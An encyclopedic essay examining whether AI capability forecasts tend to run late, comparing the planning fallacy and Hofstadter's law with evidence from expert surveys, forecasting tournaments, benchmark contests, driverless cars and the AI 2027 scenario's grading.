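# AI milestones that arrived earlier than forecast, and whether AI forecasts have a bias towards late outcomes

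## What a lateness bias is and how an early milestone could count against it

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have predicted when machines would be able to win at chess, translate a page or do any job a person can. Machines missed the dates in the most famous early forecasts, and the field acquired a reputation for running late. But commentators have cited three more recent milestones as arriving sooner than experts expected. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins with near-experimental accuracy in 2020, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which writes fluent prose on almost any subject, in 2022.

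Mathematics is a starker example. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the seven Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If everything took longer than expected, these milestones would not have come early. Either that rule is wrong about AI or it never covered forecasts of this kind, and deciding between the two requires knowing what the rule claims.

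### The planning fallacy and Hofstadter's law

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran over. *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) attributes some of this error to wishful thinking, but says the error often persists even when planners are penalized for it.

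Their explanation is that planners tend to work from the details of the case at hand rather than from how similar past cases turned out. Kahneman and Tversky called these the internal and external approaches, now usually known as the inside view and the outside view. The inside view, Kahneman and Lovallo wrote in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios". A plan describes what happens if nothing goes wrong. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather is good. Suppose there are ten such possible problems, each independent of the others and each with a 5% chance of occurring. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of delay even though no single problem seemed likely enough to plan for. Planners who sense this and add some slack usually add too little, because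 they stay close to their first estimate.

Hofstadter's law is a joking version of the same observation. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. His example was computer chess. People used to guess that a machine would be world champion in ten years, he wrote, but ten years later a machine champion still seemed more than ten years away.

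So the law was about AI from the start, and the field's record offered plenty of examples. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be taking over the hardest problems of science by about 1978. Later readers saw the planning fallacy across the whole field, because the pioneers had pictured the steps to success and left out the snags. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that people conclude from this that today's dates must be too early as well, though he also found that retellings exaggerate some of the best-known predictions.

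### Arrival forecasts and project schedules

That diagnosis applies a finding about people's own tasks to forecasts that are mostly about something else. A project schedule forecasts when a particular team will finish a particular piece of work, whereas an arrival forecast is about when anyone, by any method, will first achieve a stated capability. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) makes nearly the same distinction between "timelines" and "plans". It classes the field's founding document, the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, as a plan. The project's organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves.

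*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives a clean example of arrival forecasts, because the forecasters did not have to promise to build anything. It reports a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, who estimated when each of 32 milestones would become feasible, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The research group AI Impacts has since repeated the survey, now known as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Some respondents named the years by which they gave a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and others gave probabilities for fixed years. The 50% year is the median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it is the natural date to compare with the outcome.

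A median forecast can depend on how it is calculated. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, pooled the curves across both styles of question, and reported 2026 for AI writing a good high-school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the essayist Scott Alexander gives the median answer from the same survey as 2023, the year he judged that AI had met the milestone. AI was therefore three years early by the pooled estimate but on time by the median Alexander gives.

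Some published dates are not medians. The scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, follows the course of events its authors thought most likely, and Todd points out that their most likely date falls before their median. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Outcomes were therefore later than in the scenario, but a test of its authors' beliefs would have to use their medians. By November, another measure, the speed-up that AI now gives to AI research, was ahead of the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate by the evaluation group METR to put the lead at five months.

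### Signed errors

The signed error of a forecast is the outcome date minus the forecast date, so it is negative when a milestone arrives early and positive when it arrives late. In the 2016 survey, the median date for AI transcribing speech in a variety of accents as well as a person can was 2026. Alexander judged that this happened in 2022, which gives a signed error of 2022 − 2026 = −4 years. The error for Simon's chess prediction is positive, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's limit.

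For a set of forecasts, one can think of each signed error *e* as the sum of two parts:

*e* = *b* + *noise*

Here *b* is an amount common to all the forecasts, and noise is scatter that averages out to zero over many cases. A lateness bias is a *b* greater than zero, meaning that outcomes tend to come later than forecast. Kahneman and Tversky drew this contrast between bias and noise when they described errors of judgment as often "manifesting bias rather than confusion". We can't tell from a single error how much of it is bias and how much is noise. An error of −4 years may come from a forecaster with no bias and noise of −4, or from one with a lateness bias of 3 and noise of −7.

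The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting skill, doesn't show whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, with lower scores better, and squaring removes the sign of each gap. Someone who always expects things too soon can therefore score exactly as badly as someone who always expects them too late.

To compute a signed error, someone has to decide whether and when the event happened. Forecasters call this resolution, and it can be difficult. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of the software tasks that the best AI model would be able to complete about half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. Her median was 24 hours. Within weeks a new model was estimated to have reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI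 capabilities (again)*, concluded that she had been much too conservative. But the 95% interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might already have passed her year-end median or still have been far short of it.

Some milestones also have not happened yet, so their final forecast errors are unknown. Statisticians call this censoring, and with AI forecasts it is lopsided. A milestone with a median date of 2054 can be counted as early if it happens in 2026, but it cannot be counted as late until 2054 has passed. When Alexander graded the 2022 round of the researchers' survey a year later, he counted nine milestones that came earlier than forecast and none that came later. The soonest median date on the list was 2024, so none could have been late yet. Nine early arrivals in so short a time are still striking, but the absence of late ones is not evidence for or against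 a bias.

### Why "optimistic" is a poor word for this

Writers on forecasting often call a predicted date "optimistic" when it proves too early. The word is misleading for AI because it also means expecting things to turn out well. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) uses "optimism" to mean a bias towards early dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes superforecasters, people selected for excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, as "more pessimistic" than subject experts because they gave lower probabilities to the AI progress that occurred. Yet the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a median 5% chance that machines better than people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. Someone who expects such machines in five years is an optimist in the forecasting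 sense, even if they also expect the machines to kill everyone.

"Too early" has a similar problem. When Alexander writes that the 2016 respondents got six milestones too early, he means that their forecast dates came before the events, so the outcomes were late. It is safer to use "early" and "late" only for outcomes.

### Three strengths of the lateness claim

People who explain AI's missed dates by a bias may be claiming any of three things, and they seldom specify which.

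Taken literally, Hofstadter's law is the strongest of these claims, since it means that every outcome arrives later than forecast. A single early milestone refutes it, provided that the forecast was genuine and described the same milestone. Hardly anyone would defend the literal version, though, and an early milestone is much weaker evidence against a more considered view.

The considered view is usually that outcomes arrive later than forecast on average, which is what "lateness bias" properly means. A single early milestone is weak evidence against it. Suppose nine of ten milestones arrive five years late and one arrives ten years early. The mean signed error is (45 − 10) ÷ 10 = +3.5 years, which is still a lateness bias. An early arrival wouldn't be surprising either. If forecasts have no bias, about half of all outcomes should come before the median date. Even if a lateness bias cuts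 that share to one in five, ten independent milestones will include at least one early arrival about 89% of the time.

Refuting the claim about averages requires a set of forecasts whose signed errors average zero or less, with enough cases to rule out luck. Someone must also have collected them without knowing how they turned out, which is difficult because people remember forecasts for their errors. Donald Michie's 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists shows how much this matters. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of them expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. When Grace (2015) revisited the survey in *Michie and overoptimism*, almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet proved wrong. A collection of famous quotations from Simon and Good would have given a very different impression of what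 the profession believed. Lists of early arrivals have the same selection problem, since everyone includes Go and protein folding because they surprised people.

The narrowest claim is that outcomes arrive later than forecast when the forecaster is also the planner. This claim has the best psychological support. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports experiments in which people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, while observers overestimated how long other people's tasks would take. The claim is also the closest to what Kahneman and Tversky had proposed. They blamed the fallacy on neglect of the record of similar cases, and they noted that some forecasts have hardly any such record, such as the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukemia. Their theory gives no reason to think that arrival forecasts of this kind are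 too early, so applying it to the arrival of human-level AI stretches it.

It would count against the narrow claim if teams met or beat their own schedules on average. It would also count against it if projects overran outsiders' forecasts by as much as they overran the teams' own, because being the planner would then have nothing to do with the lateness. An early arrival doesn't show either of these, since AlphaGo's victory, for example, could have come ten years before other researchers expected it and still months behind DeepMind's internal schedule.

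There is a hint of this pattern in recent data. Todd compared forecasts with about eighteen months of AI progress up to October 2026 and found that the public, superforecasters and AI experts had all expected slower progress. The leaders of AI companies, who are the closest of these groups to being planners, gave dates that were slightly too early. What they expected in six months took between six and eighteen months. The planning fallacy is only one possible reason, since these leaders also have products to sell.

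### Three positions

One view is that AI outcomes tend to arrive later than forecast. AI Impacts' explanation is that people who expect fast progress are more likely to become experts, and forecasts of near dates are more likely to be published. This explanation doesn't depend on how people plan.

A second view is that AI milestones now arrive earlier than forecast. Its defenders can point to July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%.

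A third view is that forecast errors have no consistent direction. In Alexander's count for the 2016 survey, for example, six milestones came early and six came late.

People disagree about what experts had forecast before each celebrated surprise, and about whether the system that arrived did what the experts had meant or something narrower. They also disagree about how to interpret a run of early arrivals, which may reveal a bias or may be one good decade for a field whose forecasts are sometimes too early and sometimes too late. If forecasts of arrivals and project schedules err in opposite directions, the first two camps may both be right about the forecasts they have in mind.

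## The case that AI outcomes run late

The case for a lateness bias begins with evidence from outside AI that people underestimate how long their own work will take. The Sydney Opera House is a famous example. Buehler and colleagues recount that in 1957 its planners expected it to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. But a government that wants approval for a project has a reason to quote a low price and an early date, so this example doesn't show whether planners believe their own schedules. Forecasts by people who had nothing to gain by being wrong are better evidence.

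### Students and their theses

Kahneman and Tversky relied mostly on common knowledge in their 1979 paper on the planning fallacy. They noted that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after years of missing their own schedules. They also cited a 1970 study of power-station engineers, who underestimated how long repairs would take.

Buehler and colleagues ran a closer test in 1994. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the final semester of an honours thesis, and asked each to predict as accurately as they could when they would submit. They also asked when each would submit if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in, so the result didn't depend on anyone's memory.

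| Prediction | Average time predicted | Share of students who finished in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Most accurate prediction | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than their best estimates and about a week longer than their worst-case estimates, though a one-week gap in a sample this small could be chance. These averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still had not submitted when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later. Many students finished within five or ten days of their prediction and some ran far over it, but almost nobody finished well ahead.

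A second experiment, on ordinary jobs such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, makes it less likely that the students were showing off or giving the date they hoped for. School projects took 10.7 days against a predicted 5.8, and other projects took 9.2 against 5.0. The students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy underestimated by just as much. The students also seem to have believed their predictions. On average they were 74% sure of finishing their school projects on time, but they finished 37% of them on time. Other researchers have since found the same bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a later paper on ways to reduce it.

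The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer on their theses generally did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. Someone who thinks AI outcomes run late can therefore still use AI forecasts as a guide to which milestones will come first, and distrust only the dates.

### Why experience doesn't correct the error

The first part of the explanation is the inside view. In a third experiment, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. One planned to start on Tuesday and finish on Wednesday. Plans like this made up 71% of the students' thoughts, and possible problems 3%.

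Past experience made up only 7%, and most of that was about projects that had gone well. The students remembered their record but didn't use it. In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. Reminding students of their record was not enough to make them use it. In a fourth experiment, students had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. Of those who got no reminder, 29% finished by the time they predicted. Of those who first described how close to the deadline they usually finished, 38% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

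A further group had to calculate the date they would finish if they behaved as usual, and then write a plausible story in which that happened. Their predictions were right on average, and 60% of them finished in time. But the typical error was no smaller, because some students now expected to take too long. The experiment is about as close as any has come to Hofstadter's law, since without this exercise, people who had just been thinking about their own lateness still made no proper allowance for it.

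The rest of the explanation is that people excuse their past failures. Students blamed temporary circumstances and the details of the particular task more when explaining a deadline they had missed themselves than when explaining a friend's lateness. Buehler and colleagues imagine an academic who gets no work done at the weekend because the in-laws are visiting. The in-laws won't be there next weekend, so the academic takes home just as much work. Someone who blames each overrun on a special cause sees no reason to expect another. The psychologists concede that some of these excuses may have been true, but a true excuse affects the forecast in the same way.

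### From one person's task to a whole field

Defenders of the view that AI outcomes run late argue that experts forecast progress in a field the way students forecast when they will finish an essay, even though predicting a technology is different from predicting one's own work. On this account, an expert asked when machines will drive lists the remaining steps, perhaps better sensors, then more data, then enough testing, and estimates when the last one will be done, without allowing time for problems nobody has met yet.

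Kahneman and Tversky give some reason to expect this of experts in particular. They wrote that detailed knowledge of a case, or intense involvement in it, can hide the relevance of similar cases. Anything that makes a problem look unique has the same effect, and building a mind looks more unusual than most problems. As a remedy, they suggested comparing cases on a different measure. New products may have too little in common to compare their costs, for example, but one can still compare the percentages by which they went over budget. Similarly, a forecaster who can find no precedent for human-level AI can still check how far the dates forecast for previous AI milestones slipped.

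AI outcomes can also run late because forecasters overlook how probabilities combine. Suppose a capability needs three separate advances, and a forecaster thinks each has a 50% chance of happening by 2030. If the advances are independent, the chance of having all three by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the median date for the capability should be later than 2030. A forecaster who gives 2030 for the capability too is predicting it too early. If the advances tend to come together, for example because all of them depend on cheaper computing, the correct median is closer to 2030, but it is exactly 2030 only if they always arrive at the same time.

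All this assumes that the field has to complete the plan the forecaster has in mind. That is true of a thesis, which nobody else will write and which has no shortcut, but it may not be true of a field. If any one of the three advances would be enough, the chance of reaching the capability by 2030 is 87.5%, and a forecaster who says 2030 will usually be too cautious. The late view therefore depends on surprises in AI being mostly obstacles. It also depends on people outside a project thinking as its planners do, which the observers in Buehler's experiments did not.

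### Driverless cars

Driving fits the assumption well, since a car that handles everything except cyclists still needs a driver. There are also many public predictions to check. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Google's project, now a company called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. That was about three years late, or more if service in one suburban district doesn't count. In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous ride-hailing vehicle for 2021, but the company it was funding to build the technology closed in 2022. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

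Musk has also missed a more recent date. He suggested that half the US population might have access to robotaxis by the end of 2025, but Tesla could hardly have been further from that goal in September 2026, according to *Tesla-Chef Elon Musk kann seine Versprechen nicht einlösen* (2026). The next month Tesla set a target of the second quarter of 2027 for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. This would apply only to cars that owners put into Tesla's small robotaxi fleet, which operates within fixed areas, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. By December Musk was "99% confident" that the system would work everywhere on Earth in 2027.

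Driverless cars do now operate on a scale that would have impressed people in 2012. Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, although its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Its whole fleet was still only about 4,000 cars in October. The business also doesn't pay for itself yet. The division of Alphabet that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million (Hong, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026).

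Once a forecast's date has passed without the outcome happening, we know the outcome is late, even if we don't know how late it will be. Musk's 2019 forecast of a million Tesla robotaxis is already almost six years overdue, and nobody knows when Tesla will have that many.

These cases may be limited evidence about AI forecasts in general, because many of the best-known dates come from Musk repeating much the same promise and so are not independent tests. Musk also has an obvious reason to name early dates. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, ties Musk's confidence to Tesla's valuation of $1.68 trillion, and notes that he became more cautious minutes later when a shareholder asked about owning one of its driverless Cybercabs. If Musk doesn't believe his dates, missing them isn't an example of the planning fallacy, but the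 outcomes are still late, and readers of company announcements have to correct for that whatever the cause.

Waymo's own schedule will soon provide another test. The company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). It would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks to meet the first target.

### Radiologists and computer code

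Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who made modern neural networks possible, told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten years ended in late 2026, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

Hinton's statement combined a forecast about software's skill with advice about jobs, although people who argue that AI outcomes run late often cite it as a plain miss. Radiologists also consult with other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for mistakes, so a hospital might keep them long after software could read a scan better. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of image analysis. The survival of the profession shows that his advice was premature,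 but it doesn't establish when software reached, or will reach, the skill he forecast.

The leaders of AI companies have missed by much less than Tesla did. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn people were still writing most of the world's software, but AI took over most of the coding at the leading laboratories within about a year. This fits Todd's finding that when company leaders have forecast six months, it has taken six to eighteen. The leaders look accurate partly because they were forecasting such short periods. A delay of up to a year is small in absolute terms, but it is an overrun of up to 200% on a six-month forecast, compared with 64% for the thesis students.

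### The grading of *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario is a more systematic test because its authors included many numerical predictions and later checked them. In the scenario, AI progresses from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

The AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with how fast it moved in the scenario, so a pace of 100% would mean that reality was on schedule. The overall pace was about 65%, which means that changes that take twelve months in the scenario were taking more than eighteen. One of the clearest shortfalls was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the real one reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, and most of the descriptive claims about AI agents were on pace.

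The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% depended heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On the measure most central to the scenario, how much AI speeds up software research, the AI Futures Project's own estimate was just 17% of the prediction. Part of that gap arose because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, but this doesn't excuse the forecast, which had overestimated the starting point.

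The grades then improved. The project's preliminary figure was about 75% by July 2026, and in August its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. Revenue went from slightly ahead of the scenario to far ahead of it. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's account, Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion that month.

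Even the original 65% would be weak evidence of a bias, because the scenario was never a median forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but the team still saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still think the event will probably come after 2028. Events forecast this way will come later than the most likely date more often than not, even if the forecaster has no bias.

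For a while, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts also supported the view that AI outcomes run late. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists their forecasts for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Nine months later they were December 2030 and January 2035, so the expected date was receding much as Hofstadter had described with computer chess. But over a longer period before that, Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

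Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would lay off its human programmers to keep, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's human researchers altogether, an even chance of arriving before 2029. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues all expected one during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development.

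The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

The superhuman researcher has not arrived, so neither a forecast that moved earlier nor the medians that moved later in 2025 count as outcomes. The measured speed-up is closer to an outcome, and it came sooner than the authors expected.

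### Go, proteins and language models

People who think AI outcomes run late usually treat AlphaGo, AlphaFold and ChatGPT as exceptions, and the first two have a reasonable explanation. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and the rules determine who won. A program that predicts protein structures can check its predictions against structures that laboratories have already measured. A self-driving car has no comparably easy way to practise for a child running out from behind a van, and it can kill someone while it learns. On this account, milestones come early where a machine can get quick and reliable feedback, but most of the places where people want to use AI don't provide it, so milestones there come late.

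This explanation fits language models less well, because an essay has no equivalent of the rules that decide who wins a game of Go. The more common reply about language models is that their achievement was narrower than it looked, because they write fluently without the understanding that earlier forecasters had in mind.

The appeal to exceptions is useful only if its defenders say beforehand which milestones will be exceptions. Otherwise they can count every early arrival as an exception and keep the rule. Driverless cars support the version based on feedback, and radiology may too. The revenue of AI companies is harder to reconcile with it. That revenue depends on customers finding the systems useful in ordinary work, where feedback is often slow and unreliable, yet it has grown faster than even *AI 2027* predicted.

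## The case that AI outcomes now run early

Revenue and other measures have grown faster than forecasters expected. People who think AI outcomes now run early rely mostly on forecasts made since 2021 that give a number and a date. Their claim is about recent forecasts, so they don't need to defend Simon's or Good's.

Many of these forecasts are easier to grade than a date for human-level AI, because they concern the best score any AI system will have on a certain test on a certain day. They can be graded on that day whether progress was slower or faster than forecast, so censoring isn't a problem.

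### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people forecast what the best scores on four AI benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, which the system has to answer without being given options. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level. Of the other two, one tests how well systems recognise actions in videos, and the other how well they recognise objects in images subtly altered to fool them.

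| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Three of the four scores were higher than forecast, and those on MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The forecasters had expected a MATH score of about 52% in June 2025, so AI made almost four years of expected progress in one year. Steinhardt had thought even the 2025 forecast surprisingly bold. He had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a separate forecast, which gave only about a 25% chance of a MATH score above 50% by 2026.

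The MATH result depended on a single day, however. Google released Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical and scientific text, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Minerva raised the best score from 7% to 50%. If Google had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and MATH would have looked like a case of slow progress. But the original forecast for June 2023 would still have been too low, at 21% compared with an actual best score of 69.6%.

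Some forecasters learned from the surprise. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, after Minerva came out. A year later, the MATH score was slightly below his median forecast (at the 41st percentile) and the MMLU score was slightly above it (at the 66th). The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could read Steinhardt's forecasts, but the MMLU score was again far above their range.

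### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022, as the first results of Steinhardt's contest were coming in, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages in which participants discussed the questions in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants could change their answers until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

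Participants therefore put far more thought into these forecasts than people typically put into a survey answer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion.

By mid-2025 the organisers could grade 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about what AI could do. They covered MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

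| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' median date for Olympiad gold was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, so the signed errors are −5 and −10 years. The winning systems don't seem to have had an easier version of the contest. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the company's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no internet and no tools, and that it wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

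To see how unusual the averages are, suppose each percentage is the chance a forecaster gave to AI doing at least that well. If a forecaster had no bias and gave ranges of the right width, these chances would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and would average 50% over many questions. The probability that four independent ones add up to *s* or less would be *s*⁴/24, for *s* up to 1. The superforecasters' four add up to 0.389, and a total that low or lower would happen by luck about once in a thousand tries. The experts' four add up to 0.985, and a total that low or lower would happen by luck about 4% of the time.

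The four questions are not independent, though, because a model that improves at one of these tests will usually improve at the others. The experts' figures may also come from very few people, since only five to nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about general AI. It is therefore safer to conclude that both groups underestimated progress than that AI specialists are better forecasters than superforecasters.

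Steinhardt suggests that part of the difference may be because the experts heard about Minerva sooner than the superforecasters did. Minerva came out at about the time the superforecasters' first-stage answers were due. They had not foreseen it, and gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%.

General caution about technology doesn't explain the errors, since the same participants expected faster progress in climate technology than occurred.

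### Forecasts since 2025

By 2025 forecasters had seen ChatGPT and the models that followed it, so they had less reason to be surprised by AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters for predictions. It also surveys the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts and his own with what happened.

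One question was about FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Todd predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, faster progress than most of the panel expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

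The panel's other forecasts missed by less. Most participants expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined sales of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Outcomes have run early mainly on tests of ability and in the companies' sales.

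Censoring affects part of Todd's comparison, because he was writing in October 2026 and some of the forecasts were for December. The results for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and they also came earlier than forecast.

Another set of forecasts for the end of 2025 was much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with the results. On FrontierMath, the median was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The errors went in both directions, as AI did much better than forecast on a cybersecurity test and somewhat worse on SWE-bench Verified. Many of the respondents answered after OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for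 the end of 2025. So the earlier respondents were more than a year too slow, but adding the later answers made the overall median almost exactly right.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether this would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% two years after the first score, while doubling every six months gives 32%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, but assuming that they double has worked better for low scores.

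### Software tasks

LEAP also asked about a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had passed the public's forecast and almost reached the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

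Cotra's median forecast for the same date was 24 hours on the easier version, which requires success only half the time. When she made it in January, the best model could do tasks of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. She went higher to allow for a recent speed-up, but gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Soon afterwards, a new model was estimated at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, but the results on individual tasks were clearer. METR had 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model completed 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

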